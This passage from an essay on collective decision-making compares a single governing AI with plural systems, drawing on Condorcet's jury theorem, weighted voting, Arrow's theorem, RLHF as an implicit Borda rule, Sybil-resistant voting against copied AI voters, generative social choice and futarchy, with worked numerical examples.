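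Voters' errors can also be correlated without any copying, because some questions are harder than others. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions for fourteen independent advisers who are right 70 percent of the time on average. If every question is equally hard, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time. If the advisers are right 51 percent of the time on half the questions and 89 percent on the other half, the majority's accuracy drops to 76.5 percent, because it is almost always right on the easy questions but only slightly better than chance on the hard ones. A city whose advisers average 70 percent on a test may therefore get a less accurate majority than Condorcet's formula predicts.

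Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case of this. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that as the number of answers to a question grows, the vote settles on the one the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, a vote over a thousand answers will be wrong almost every time.

Condorcet's theorem can be repaired, but the repaired version gives a weaker guarantee. Votes can be treated as independent if everything the voters have in common, such as the evidence they all saw, is held fixed. But when that evidence is misleading, the theorem's other assumption fails, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that assumes only that evidence is helpful more often than it is misleading to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but they remain fallible. If the evidence always points one way or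 the other, their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which it points the right way. In the first copying example, the voters are all misled on 9 percent of questions, so their accuracy can never exceed 91 percent.

### How much weight each judge should have

The city could also let the governor vote alongside the eleven voters, which would make the governor one participant in a plural system. Giving each of the twelve one vote is a poor way to do this. If a coin toss breaks ties, they are right 94.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the governor alone.

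Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best rule for independent judges of known accuracy, when both answers are equally likely at the outset. Suppose some judges vote yes and the rest vote no. If yes is correct, the probability of exactly these votes is *p* for each yes-voter times 1 − *p* for each no-voter. If no is correct, it is 1 − *p* for each yes-voter times *p* for each no-voter. Dividing one probability by the other gives

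(product of p/(1 − p) over the yes-voters) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the no-voters)

The quantity p/(1 − p) is a judge's odds of being right, so the group should choose the side whose odds multiply to the larger number. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, as Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, spell out. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each judge has the weight

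w = log(p/(1 − p))

The governor's odds are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, and each voter's are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Three voters who all disagree with the governor have combined odds of 12.7 to 1, which is less than 19, so they can never change the best decision. The city might as well not ask them. Four have 29.6 to 1, so they should overrule the governor if they are unanimous. That seldom happens, and it raises accuracy only a little:

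0.95 × (1 − 0.3⁴) + 0.05 × 0.7⁴ = 0.954

The left-hand term covers cases where the governor is right and at least one of the four does not oppose it. The right-hand term covers cases where the governor is wrong and all four correct it.

The gain is much larger with all eleven voters. Opposing votes among them cancel, so the eleven should overrule the governor whenever at least eight of them vote against it.

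| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority of the eleven independent voters | 92.2% |
| Governor alone | 95.0% |
| Governor and eleven independent voters, one vote each | 94.5% |
| Governor and eleven independent voters, log-odds weights | 97.4% |
| Governor and eleven voters who all copy one signal on 30% of questions, same weights | 89.2% |
| Governor and the same copying voters, best rule for that case | 96.6% |

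A group that is less accurate than the governor can therefore still improve accuracy when combined with it, cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. To pass the best-member test, a mixture that includes the strongest AI only has to be more accurate than that AI alone, and the weaker members are useful if they catch some of its mistakes.

Copying makes the pooled judgment much less accurate than the governor's own. When all eleven repeat the same mistaken report, their combined weight overrules a governor that was probably right. A city that knew about the copying could recover most of the gain by letting a vote of nine to two overrule the governor but ignoring a vote of eleven to nothing, since in this example a unanimous vote nearly always means that everyone copied. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) describes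 a more extreme case, in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which one. If all three agree, their answer must be wrong, and the group should do the opposite.

These figures assume that the governor makes its mistakes independently of the voters. If it learned from the same report as the voters, they would catch fewer of its mistakes. The weights also require the city to know how accurate each participant is. If the governor were actually right 90 percent of the time, its odds would be 9 to 1, and three unanimous voters should overrule it. A city that overestimated the governor's accuracy because of an inflated benchmark score would ignore useful objections.

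The rule for combining judgments matters a lot even when no single judge stands out. Shapley and Grofman consider five independent judges, two of them right 90 percent of the time and three right 60 percent. An ordinary majority vote is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than either of the two best judges alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the judge is right raises this to 92.7 percent. With these weights, the two best judges decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The human-AI confirmation tree, in which a second person decides if the first person and an AI disagree, works similarly.

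A judge's weight depends only on that judge's accuracy, but the judge's influence also depends on the other judges. A judge who is right 70 percent of the time should decide alone if the other two are right 60 and 55 percent of the time. If the weakest judge improves to 65 percent, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote, because any two judges now outweigh the third.

### Averaging numerical estimates

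The city could also ask for estimates of ridership instead of a yes or no. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how much a committee of neural networks gains from averaging. Their identity is a more general form of the diversity prediction theorem, because it allows the members to have unequal weights. Let *f* be the true number, vᵢ the estimate of member *i*, and wᵢ that member's weight, where the weights are not negative and add up to one. The pooled estimate V is the weighted average, and

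(V − f)² = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − f)² − Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − V)²

The last sum measures how much the members disagree. The identity comes from writing each member's error as (vᵢ − V) + (V − f), squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term disappears because the members' weighted deviations from their average, V, sum to zero.

Like the simpler theorem, the identity guarantees only that the pool is at least as accurate as the average member. The pool is more accurate than the best member only if the disagreement is larger than the gap between the average squared error and the best member's squared error.

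Suppose the true ridership is 1,000 and two models with equal weights estimate 900 and 1,200. Their squared errors are 10,000 and 40,000, an average of 25,000, and their disagreement is 22,500. The pool's squared error is the difference, 2,500, which is lower than either model's. The errors partly cancel because one estimate is too low and the other is too high. Now suppose the models estimate 1,200 and 1,500. Their disagreement is still 22,500, but their average squared error is 145,000, so the pool's is 122,500, about three times that of the better model. Both estimates are too high, so no average of them can be lower than 1,200.

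Fortuna and Bertalanič express the same limit in terms of effective votes. If every member has the same bias *b* and the rest of its error has variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ² / (effective number of votes)

Adding members to a panel can reduce only the part of its error that depends on σ², the variance of the members' judgments. If a city's models all overestimate bus demand by 300 riders, a panel of a thousand such models will too, and its estimate will look more precise.

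The disagreement term is useful because the city can calculate it before anyone knows the true ridership. Krogh and Vedelsby show that the models' average squared error can't be lower than this term. If the models disagree widely about a bus line, at least some of them must be badly wrong, and the city has good reason to investigate further. If they agree closely, they may all be right or they may share the same mistake.

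The identity also explains why a weaker member can improve a pool more than a stronger one. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best way to combine five forecasts from a choice of five models, using 113 questions about future events. Their score gives 0 points for always answering 50 percent and 100 points for perfect foresight. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, yet leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from the others, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could largely replace each other. The researchers picked the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so its advantage is probably somewhat inflated. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can also be too inaccurate, or too similar to the rest, to deserve any weight.

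### Does diversity trump ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity in 2004. Their theorem is about searching for a good solution rather than voting or estimating. In their model, a team starts with a proposal. One member improves it as far as they can, then another takes over, and the team stops when nobody can improve it further.

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible solutions, exactly one of which is best, and members all of whom agree on how good each solution is. It also assumes that no member ever makes a proposal worse. No member can reach the best solution from every starting point, but for every solution short of the best, at least one type of problem-solver can improve on it. One type is also better on average than every other. Hong and Page draw a population at random from these types, with repeats allowed. They conclude that, if the population is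 large enough, a sufficiently large team picked from it at random will outperform an equally large team of its individually best members.

Suppose three programs search for the best of four bus timetables, worth 60, 70, 80 and 100 points. Program A gets stuck if it starts at the timetable worth 80, B at the one worth 70 and C at the one worth 60. From any other starting point, each program finds the best timetable. From a random start, A averages 95 points, B 92.5 and C 90. Two copies of A still average 95, because they get stuck in the same place. B and C together always reach 100, because each can continue where the other stops. In a large enough population of these programs, the best individual members are all copies of A, while a large random team will almost certainly include B and C.

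The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She argued that the theorem needed repair and that the repaired version is close to trivial, because its assumptions make all members of the expert team identical, with the same weakness, and ensure that for each weakness somebody in the pool can fix it. Thompson also argued that the computer experiments accompanying the theorem showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the results of those experiments. Defenders of the theorem can also accept that its proof is simple, because it still shows that picking the best individuals can produce a worse team.

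Thompson is right that the theorem does not show how often this happens. Her objection is weakest when the theorem is used to choose AI models, because a team of clones is a realistic option there. A city could easily run fifty copies of the top-ranked model, and the theorem gives it a reason to try several different models instead. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer a diverse team to a governor that always finds the best solution, because it assumes that no such governor exists.

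In 2021 Jonathan Benson raised an objection that matters more for politics, which is that the theorem assumes members recognise a better solution as soon as someone proposes it. That assumption is reasonable for a timetable that a computer can score, but the effects of a housing policy may take decades to appear and depend on many other things. If members cannot tell which proposal is better, they may replace a good one with a worse one. This weakens Landemore's use of the theorem for the complicated problems on which she thinks an inclusive group is most useful.

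Studies of human groups also suggest that the value of diversity depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate. This fits Benson's objection, but the study's group members worked separately, so it did not test whether discussion would have helped.

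### Disagreement that people can see

A panel can be accurate and still look unreliable. Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent as a vote with at least two advisers on each side, and calculate how often people who consult a panel would see it. With fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time, but about 95 percent of votes show visible dissent. Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and visible dissent more likely. If each adviser is right less than 80 percent of the time, visible dissent eventually becomes more common than a correct majority as advisers are added. At 80 percent or above, it never becomes more common, but it can still be frequent. For example, twenty advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time almost never produce a wrong majority, but they show visible dissent on about 61 percent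 of questions.

People who see such a split have some reason to be less confident. If fourteen advisers at 70 percent divide eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5 percent of the time. The general formula, for a majority that leads by *d* votes, is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

Given the advisers' accuracy, the chance that the majority is right depends on its margin, not on the size of the panel. An eight-to-six vote is only as reliable as two advisers agreeing, because the other twelve votes cancel. A ten-to-four vote is right 99.4 percent of the time. The margin therefore helps to identify doubtful questions. If the panel could also consult the governor, who is right 95 percent of the time, the log-odds rule would follow the panel at ten to four and the governor at eight to six.

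Showing only the majority's answer would hide this information, but showing fourteen separate verdicts might make people distrust a panel that is usually right. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing these two displays with one that gives the margin, an estimate of confidence and an explanation of how much disagreement to expect. They also advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. Their work is purely mathematical and cannot show how people would react, which they leave to future experiments.

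When advisers rarely disagree, they may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. Adding a strong common influence reduced visible splits from about 95 percent of questions to 63 percent. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in twenty million questions. With the common influence, this happened about once in 66 questions, and people consulting the panel could not tell those votes from unanimous votes for the right answer.

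## Combining preferences that conflict

The accuracy theorems assume that a right answer exists before anyone votes. When residents disagree only because they want different things, there is no right answer, so a voter's probability of being right is meaningless. A resident who votes for the park because she would use it has not made a mistake that adding more voters could correct.

When there are only two options, majority voting can also be justified as fair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to support. The last condition means that if votes switch to an option, the change never hurts that option and breaks any tie in its favour.

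With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Bus line | Library |
| Ben | Bus line | Library | Park |
| Carla | Library | Park | Bus line |

Ana and Carla prefer the park to the bus line, Ana and Ben prefer the bus line to the library, and Ben and Carla prefer the library to the park. Whatever the city builds, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative. If the city holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order picks the final winner. The library wins if the first vote is between the park and the bus line, and the bus line wins if the first vote is between the library and the park.

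### Arrow's theorem and strategic voting

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better counting cannot remove this problem entirely. His theorem covers every rule that turns the rankings of two or more people over three or more options into a collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions:

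- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only a dictatorship meets all four, meaning a rule under which one person's preference between any two options always prevails.

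Most voting rules give up the last condition, and the choice of rule can then decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters, whose three options are renamed here:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Bus line | Library |
| 4 | Park | Library | Bus line |
| 9 | Bus line | Library | Park |
| 4 | Library | Park | Bus line |
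| 2 | Library | Bus line | Park |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The library wins with 25 points, ahead of the bus line with 24 and the park with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the library, which has the fewest first places, and the park then beats the bus line 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, the park beats the bus line, the bus line beats the library, and the library beats the park. The ranked pairs rule breaks this cycle by dropping the closest result, the park's win over the bus line, so the bus line comes first.

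The same ballots show a drawback of giving up independence. If the city withdraws the park, which came last under the Borda count, the bus line beats the library 13 to 10.

Voters can also manipulate the rule. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, either one voter always decides or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Under the Borda count above, two of the nine voters who want the bus line could move the library to the bottom of their ballots. The library would drop to 23 points and the bus line would win with 24.

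Both theorems apply when people can hold any preferences, and the problem is milder when preferences have more structure. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's response. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the others a 6. The average is 5, and the dissenter can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 whatever the dissenter reports, so exaggerating doesn't help. A city could use a median to decide how much to spend on one park, where each resident has an ideal amount and likes a budget less the further it is from that amount. Choices between parks, buses and libraries seldom have this structure.

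### Agreeing on the reasons but not the conclusion

A group that has to give reasons for its decisions faces a related problem, the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

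| Question | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each employee is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three premises while every employee rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the group votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, it buys a guard that every member voted against. If it votes only on the conclusion, it keeps the pay rise but cannot give reasons that a majority accepts.

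List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat members alike, decide every proposition by the same rule and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting is still consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other.

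The design of a plural system can create this dilemma. Suppose a city asks a panel of models whether a bus line would be well used and affordable, and asks residents whether to build it. The models may accept both premises while the residents reject the bus line. The city needs to decide beforehand which answer prevails, or whether the residents may have reasons that the premises left out.

### The rule inside a single AI

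A single governing AI can produce one consistent plan, but it would still have to disappoint the same people. In the workplace example, a consistent AI must either overrule all three employees on the conclusion or overrule a majority on at least one premise.

Arrow's theorem also applies to any method of turning people's rankings into a collective one, whether clerks or a neural network carry it out. An AI that ignored everyone's wishes could be consistent, but it would sometimes reject what everyone wanted. An AI that serves many people has to weigh their wishes against one another, so it applies an aggregation rule even if nobody wrote one down. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* therefore treats an AI system's whole behaviour, from people's input to its output, as a voting rule that researchers can test. For example, a city could test for anonymity, which requires that voters'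 identities make no difference, by swapping the names on two residents' letters and checking whether the budget the model produces changes.

Residents may still have reason to misstate their preferences strategically when they write to a model, just as they do when they vote, because Gibbard's proof covers any procedure that does not use chance, whatever form people's input takes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, combines people's preferences by a hidden rule. People compare pairs of a model's responses and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the people comparing responses disagree, the scores rank responses by their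 Borda count, which here is a response's average chance of being preferred to another response.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The reward model predicts that response *y* beats response *z* with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where *r* is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until, for every response *y*,

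average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the responses *z* = Borda count of *y*

The left side rises whenever r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

This rule can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that seeing the information costs 80 percent of users 1 point each and gives the other 20 percent 10 points each. Showing it would raise the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80 percent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

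The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score many responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict, the rule becomes Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. Real systems may therefore depart from the Borda count, but the rule they follow instead is even harder for the public to identify. If a trained model then reads residents' letters and writes a budget, it adds another unpublished rule.

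Developers can make the rule for combining preferences explicit. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank the responses and combining the jurors' rankings with a chosen voting rule before training the reward model. The public could then argue about the rule, although Arrow's theorem would still limit what any rule could achieve.

### What a model can learn that a ballot cannot

The best reply on behalf of a single AI is that Arrow's theorem assumes very little information. A ranking shows that Ana prefers the park to the bus line, but not by how much or why. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that good social decisions need richer information, such as comparable measures of people's welfare. Interviews by a model could reveal that one resident needs the bus to get to hospital, while another would merely enjoy a shorter walk.

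Scores can break the three-way cycle. Suppose the residents value the options as follows:

| Resident | Park | Bus line | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 20 | 12 |

Their rankings are the same as before, but the bus line now has a clear lead because Ana likes it almost as much as the park.

More detailed questions can help even without interviews. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even an unlimited number of comparisons pooled from different people cannot always reveal which option has the highest average benefit. But Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal how preferences are distributed across the population. The time people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

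The totals in the table are meaningful only if 10 points for Ana represent as much benefit as 10 points for Ben. Arrow thought such comparisons between people had no meaning. People who accept them still have to choose how to combine the benefits. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both options have the same average, but multiplying people's benefits together, a measure called Nash welfare, gives the first option a higher score. Further interviews cannot settle which measure is right.

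Richer information also gives people more to exaggerate. If Carla knows that the model adds up needs, she has a reason to describe the library as a matter of life and death. A plural system can also collect the same information, for instance by having an AI agent interview each resident and using a published formula to add up the scores. The value of richer information is therefore a strong reason to ask people more than a ballot does, but a much weaker reason to let a single model decide. The model's remaining advantage is that it can weigh unusual reasons that no formula covers, but residents cannot check the weights.

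### Who gets a vote

When people and AI vote together, an operator can change the result by adding copies of a model, a problem that ordinary elections largely avoid. Suppose 60 residents vote 36 to 24 for option A over option B. An operator then enrols 20 copies of one model, all of which vote for B. B now wins 44 to 36, although three in five residents voted against it, and 13 copies would have been enough to change the result.

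This is a Sybil attack if the operator does it on purpose by posing as many separate participants. It can also happen unintentionally, if twenty city departments each enrol an AI assistant and all the assistants use the same model.

The city could give the copies less weight on questions of fact because their errors are correlated, but on questions of value, weight should depend on who has a claim to be heard. Two neighbours who agree because they read the same newspaper still deserve two votes, since both will live with the result. Running a model twenty times does not create twenty claims, unless the copies represent twenty people.

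One remedy is to allow one vote per independent source. The copies then share a single vote and A wins 36 to 25. But it is hard to find out which agents share a source. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proved that no method can do this in general using only the agents' reports, because identical reports may come from one piece of evidence or from several. In an experiment with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, Bara increased the number of reports that shared a source from 1 to 32. When a method treated these reports as independent, its estimated ranges became far too narrow, and the share that contained the true value fell from 94 to 26 percent.

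Looking for similar wording did not solve the problem. The number of sources that a duplicate-finding method detected changed by about 1.4 when the reports presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold. Bara's work concerns evidence about facts, but a city counting AI voters would face the same difficulty. The city would need trustworthy records of the model and instructions behind each agent, and operators who want extra votes would have an incentive to falsify them.

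Clone-proof voting rules mostly address copied options rather than copied voters. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters may split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. A clone-proof rule prevents this, which would be useful if an AI flooded a city with near-identical proposals. The Borda count is very vulnerable to such copies. But a clone-proof rule can still let 20 copied voters decide a vote between two options.

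A voting rule that protects against copied voters is called false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by voting under several names. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no such rule can also meet two other reasonable conditions, that nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home and that all options are treated alike. A city could, for instance, adopt a change only if every ballot supports it. Extra copies would then gain nothing, but a single objector could block any change for ever.

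*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020) studies less drastic rules, which favour the status quo by adding imaginary votes for it. If A is the status quo and the city adds 20 such votes, A beats B by 56 to 44. To win, B would need at least 51 of the 80 votes cast. Even if all 20 copies voted for B, it would still need the votes of 31 residents, a majority of them.

This protection also makes it harder for residents to pass changes they want. If the copies oppose a change, 51 of the 60 residents would have to support it. If fake voters make up a share *s* of all voters, a change needs more than (1 + s)/2 of the votes to be safe from them, and the real voters hold only 1 − s. Once *s* reaches one third, even unanimous residents cannot change anything. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) gives the same limit. The city must also know roughly how many fake voters there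 are.

Proof of personhood addresses the problem at registration. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses tools that would let people show online that they are real while keeping their privacy. If voting requires a credential and each resident can get only one, the copies are excluded and A wins 36 to 24. But whoever issues the credentials controls who can vote, and people who cannot get one lose their say. People can also sell their credentials or let an AI fill in their ballots. If all 60 residents delegate to the same model, their 60 votes may reflect only one opinion.

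The city could also give AIs advisory status, with no votes. A again wins 36 to 24, and residents can still use the models' forecasts. This seems the best default for questions of value, because a model that represents nobody has no obvious claim to a share of the decision. The city would still need some proof of personhood to keep disguised AIs from voting. Advisors can also influence a result without voting, for instance by talking more than everyone else, an effect Anthis and colleagues measured. On questions of fact, removing the models' votes may make decisions less accurate.

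### Generative social choice

The rules so far choose among options already listed. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write new options and a fixed algorithm to ensure that the result represents people in proportion to their numbers. Their process produces a short list of statements that together reflect a population's opinions.

Suppose 100 people have written down their views and the city wants five statements, so that each statement should represent 20 people. The language model has two jobs. It predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and it writes statements that a group of a given size would rate highly. The process then runs as follows:

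1. The model writes the statement that does best by the rating of its 20th most favourable reader, so that at least 20 people rate it as highly as possible.
2. The algorithm adds this statement to the list and assigns the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings to it.
3. It sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with everyone who is left, until there are five statements.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This means that if any group of 20 or more people are all assigned to statements they rate below 5, no statement that anyone could write would be rated 5 or higher by all of them. The same holds for every other rating level.

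Suppose such a group existed. When the algorithm first set one of its members aside, the whole group was still available, so the model could have written the statement they all rate at 5 or higher. The statement it wrote was at least as good by its own measure, so all 20 people assigned to that statement, including that member, must rate it at 5 or higher. This contradicts the assumption that every member's rating was below 5.

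Real models do neither task perfectly. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and used GPT-4o to predict their ratings of statements on a seven-point scale. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. Of the five statements in the resulting list, three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

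A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when the researchers instead gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements, so most of the success did not depend on the algorithm. But the algorithm's list was further from violating the proportionality condition, which would require a dissatisfied group of 20. The largest dissatisfied group the researchers found had five people for the algorithm's list and nine for the other list, although they could test each list only against the other's statements.

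In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out that the original guarantee breaks down when the model makes mistakes, and they design a process whose guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. A neglected group may then have to be larger than proportionality would require, or much more dissatisfied, before the guarantee protects it. The process works even when the size of the model's errors is unknown, but residents then cannot tell how much protection they have. In tests on drug reviews and an online public discussion, the process beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

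Fish and colleagues also warn that the process is not yet ready for important decisions, because participants could hide instructions to the model in their answers and the model may be biased against some groups or views. They suggest letting people vote on one another's statements alongside the model's list, and adopting the list only if none of those statements reveals a neglected group, so that people have the final word on whether the list represents them. A city would still need another rule to choose a policy, because a fair list of opinions about abortion or bus lines can contain contradictory statements.

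## Prediction markets and human juries that steer competing AIs

As an alternative to a single governing AI, Vitalik Buterin proposes governing by a simple public rule under which any AI, person or team can compete. The competitors handle most of the work, such as forecasting a policy's effects or proposing how to divide a fund, while people supply a few carefully considered judgments. Under the rule, each competitor's influence depends on how well its answers match those judgments or a measured outcome, so nobody has to know beforehand which AI is best.

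The design assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Residents could not rank 5,000 possible street repairs, but they could probably compare two of them. The assumption fails when people lack the knowledge to check, for instance when judging whether a cracked water main is more urgent than a corroded bridge. It also fails when a policy takes twenty years to show its effects, or when a competitor can make a wrong answer look right. Checking a sample also reveals little about the rest if competitors can guess which answers people will check.

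### Futarchy

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a later event. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, in which people vote on a measure of success and use a prediction market to choose the policies expected to raise it.

Suppose residents vote to judge transport policy by the percentage of people who say, a year later, that getting to work is easy. The city is choosing between a bus line and cycle lanes, and opens a market for each. A bus contract pays one franc per percentage point if the city builds the bus line, and a cycle contract pays at the same rate if it builds the cycle lanes. A trader who expects 66 percent with the bus line will buy bus contracts at any price below 66 francs. One who expects 58 percent will sell them at any price above 58 francs.

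When trading closes, a bus contract costs 62 francs and a cycle contract 57, so the city builds the bus line and the market refunds everyone who traded cycle contracts. If a year later 66 percent of people say that getting to work is easy, anyone who bought a bus contract at 62 francs gains 4 francs, and the seller loses 4.

The residents choose the measure of what they value, and the traders, who may be people or AI models, forecast the results on that measure. Traders who forecast well earn money, so they can move prices more next time. But a rich trader who forecasts poorly can also move prices until the losses mount up.

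### Why a conditional price can mislead

The main objection to futarchy is that a price conditional on a policy being chosen does not measure the policy's causal effect. The bus price estimates how things will go in cases where the city builds the bus line, and those cases may be unusually good.

Suppose the cycle lanes would bring the measure to 71 percent in a boom and 51 percent in a slump, and the bus line to 68 and 48. The bus line is 3 points worse either way. A boom and a slump are equally likely, and the council keeps the final say. Traders expect it to choose the bus line, which is more expensive, in 70 percent of booms but only 30 percent of slumps. Fair prices are then

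bus: 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 48 = 62

cycle lanes: 0.3 × 71 + 0.7 × 51 = 57

The prices are the same as before, but the market now favours the worse policy by 5 points because choosing a bus line is a sign of a boom.

One proposed fix is to require the city to follow the closing prices and decide at once, so that officials cannot act on news the traders lack. Another is to let the officials trade, so that prices reflect what they know. Neither fully removes the problem, since a policy may win because a few traders know something the others don't.

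The city could more reliably choose the policy by lottery in 5 percent of its decisions and refund all trades in the other 95 percent. The lottery is as likely to pick the bus line in a slump as in a boom, so the fair prices become 58 for the bus line and 61 for the cycle lanes, which is the right order. But the city must sometimes adopt a policy that it expects to be worse. Each contract also counts only 2.5 percent of the time, so traders would need stakes 40 times as large to have the same incentive to do research.

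### Optimism's contest between a market and a council

Optimism, an organisation that coordinates a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, tried elements of futarchy in 2025 to find out whether a market would choose better grants than its Grants Council. The market and the council each picked five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The measure of success was growth over 84 days in total value locked, the dollar value of what users have deposited in a project's software.

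The market and the council both picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, deposits in the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's picks included the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst. Because only three picks on each side differed, this is very weak evidence that the market chooses better.

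The market's forecasts were much worse than its choices. The forecasts for the five projects it picked added up to $239 million of growth, roughly $200 million too much. The highest was $59 million for Rocket Pool, which gained nothing. People seem to have been confused about whether the measure counted deposits in Rocket Pool itself or deposits elsewhere of the token it issues. The traders used play money, so they lost no real money by exaggerating, and those who wanted a project to win had a reason to bid up its price. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots from the sign-ups, leaving 430 forecasters.

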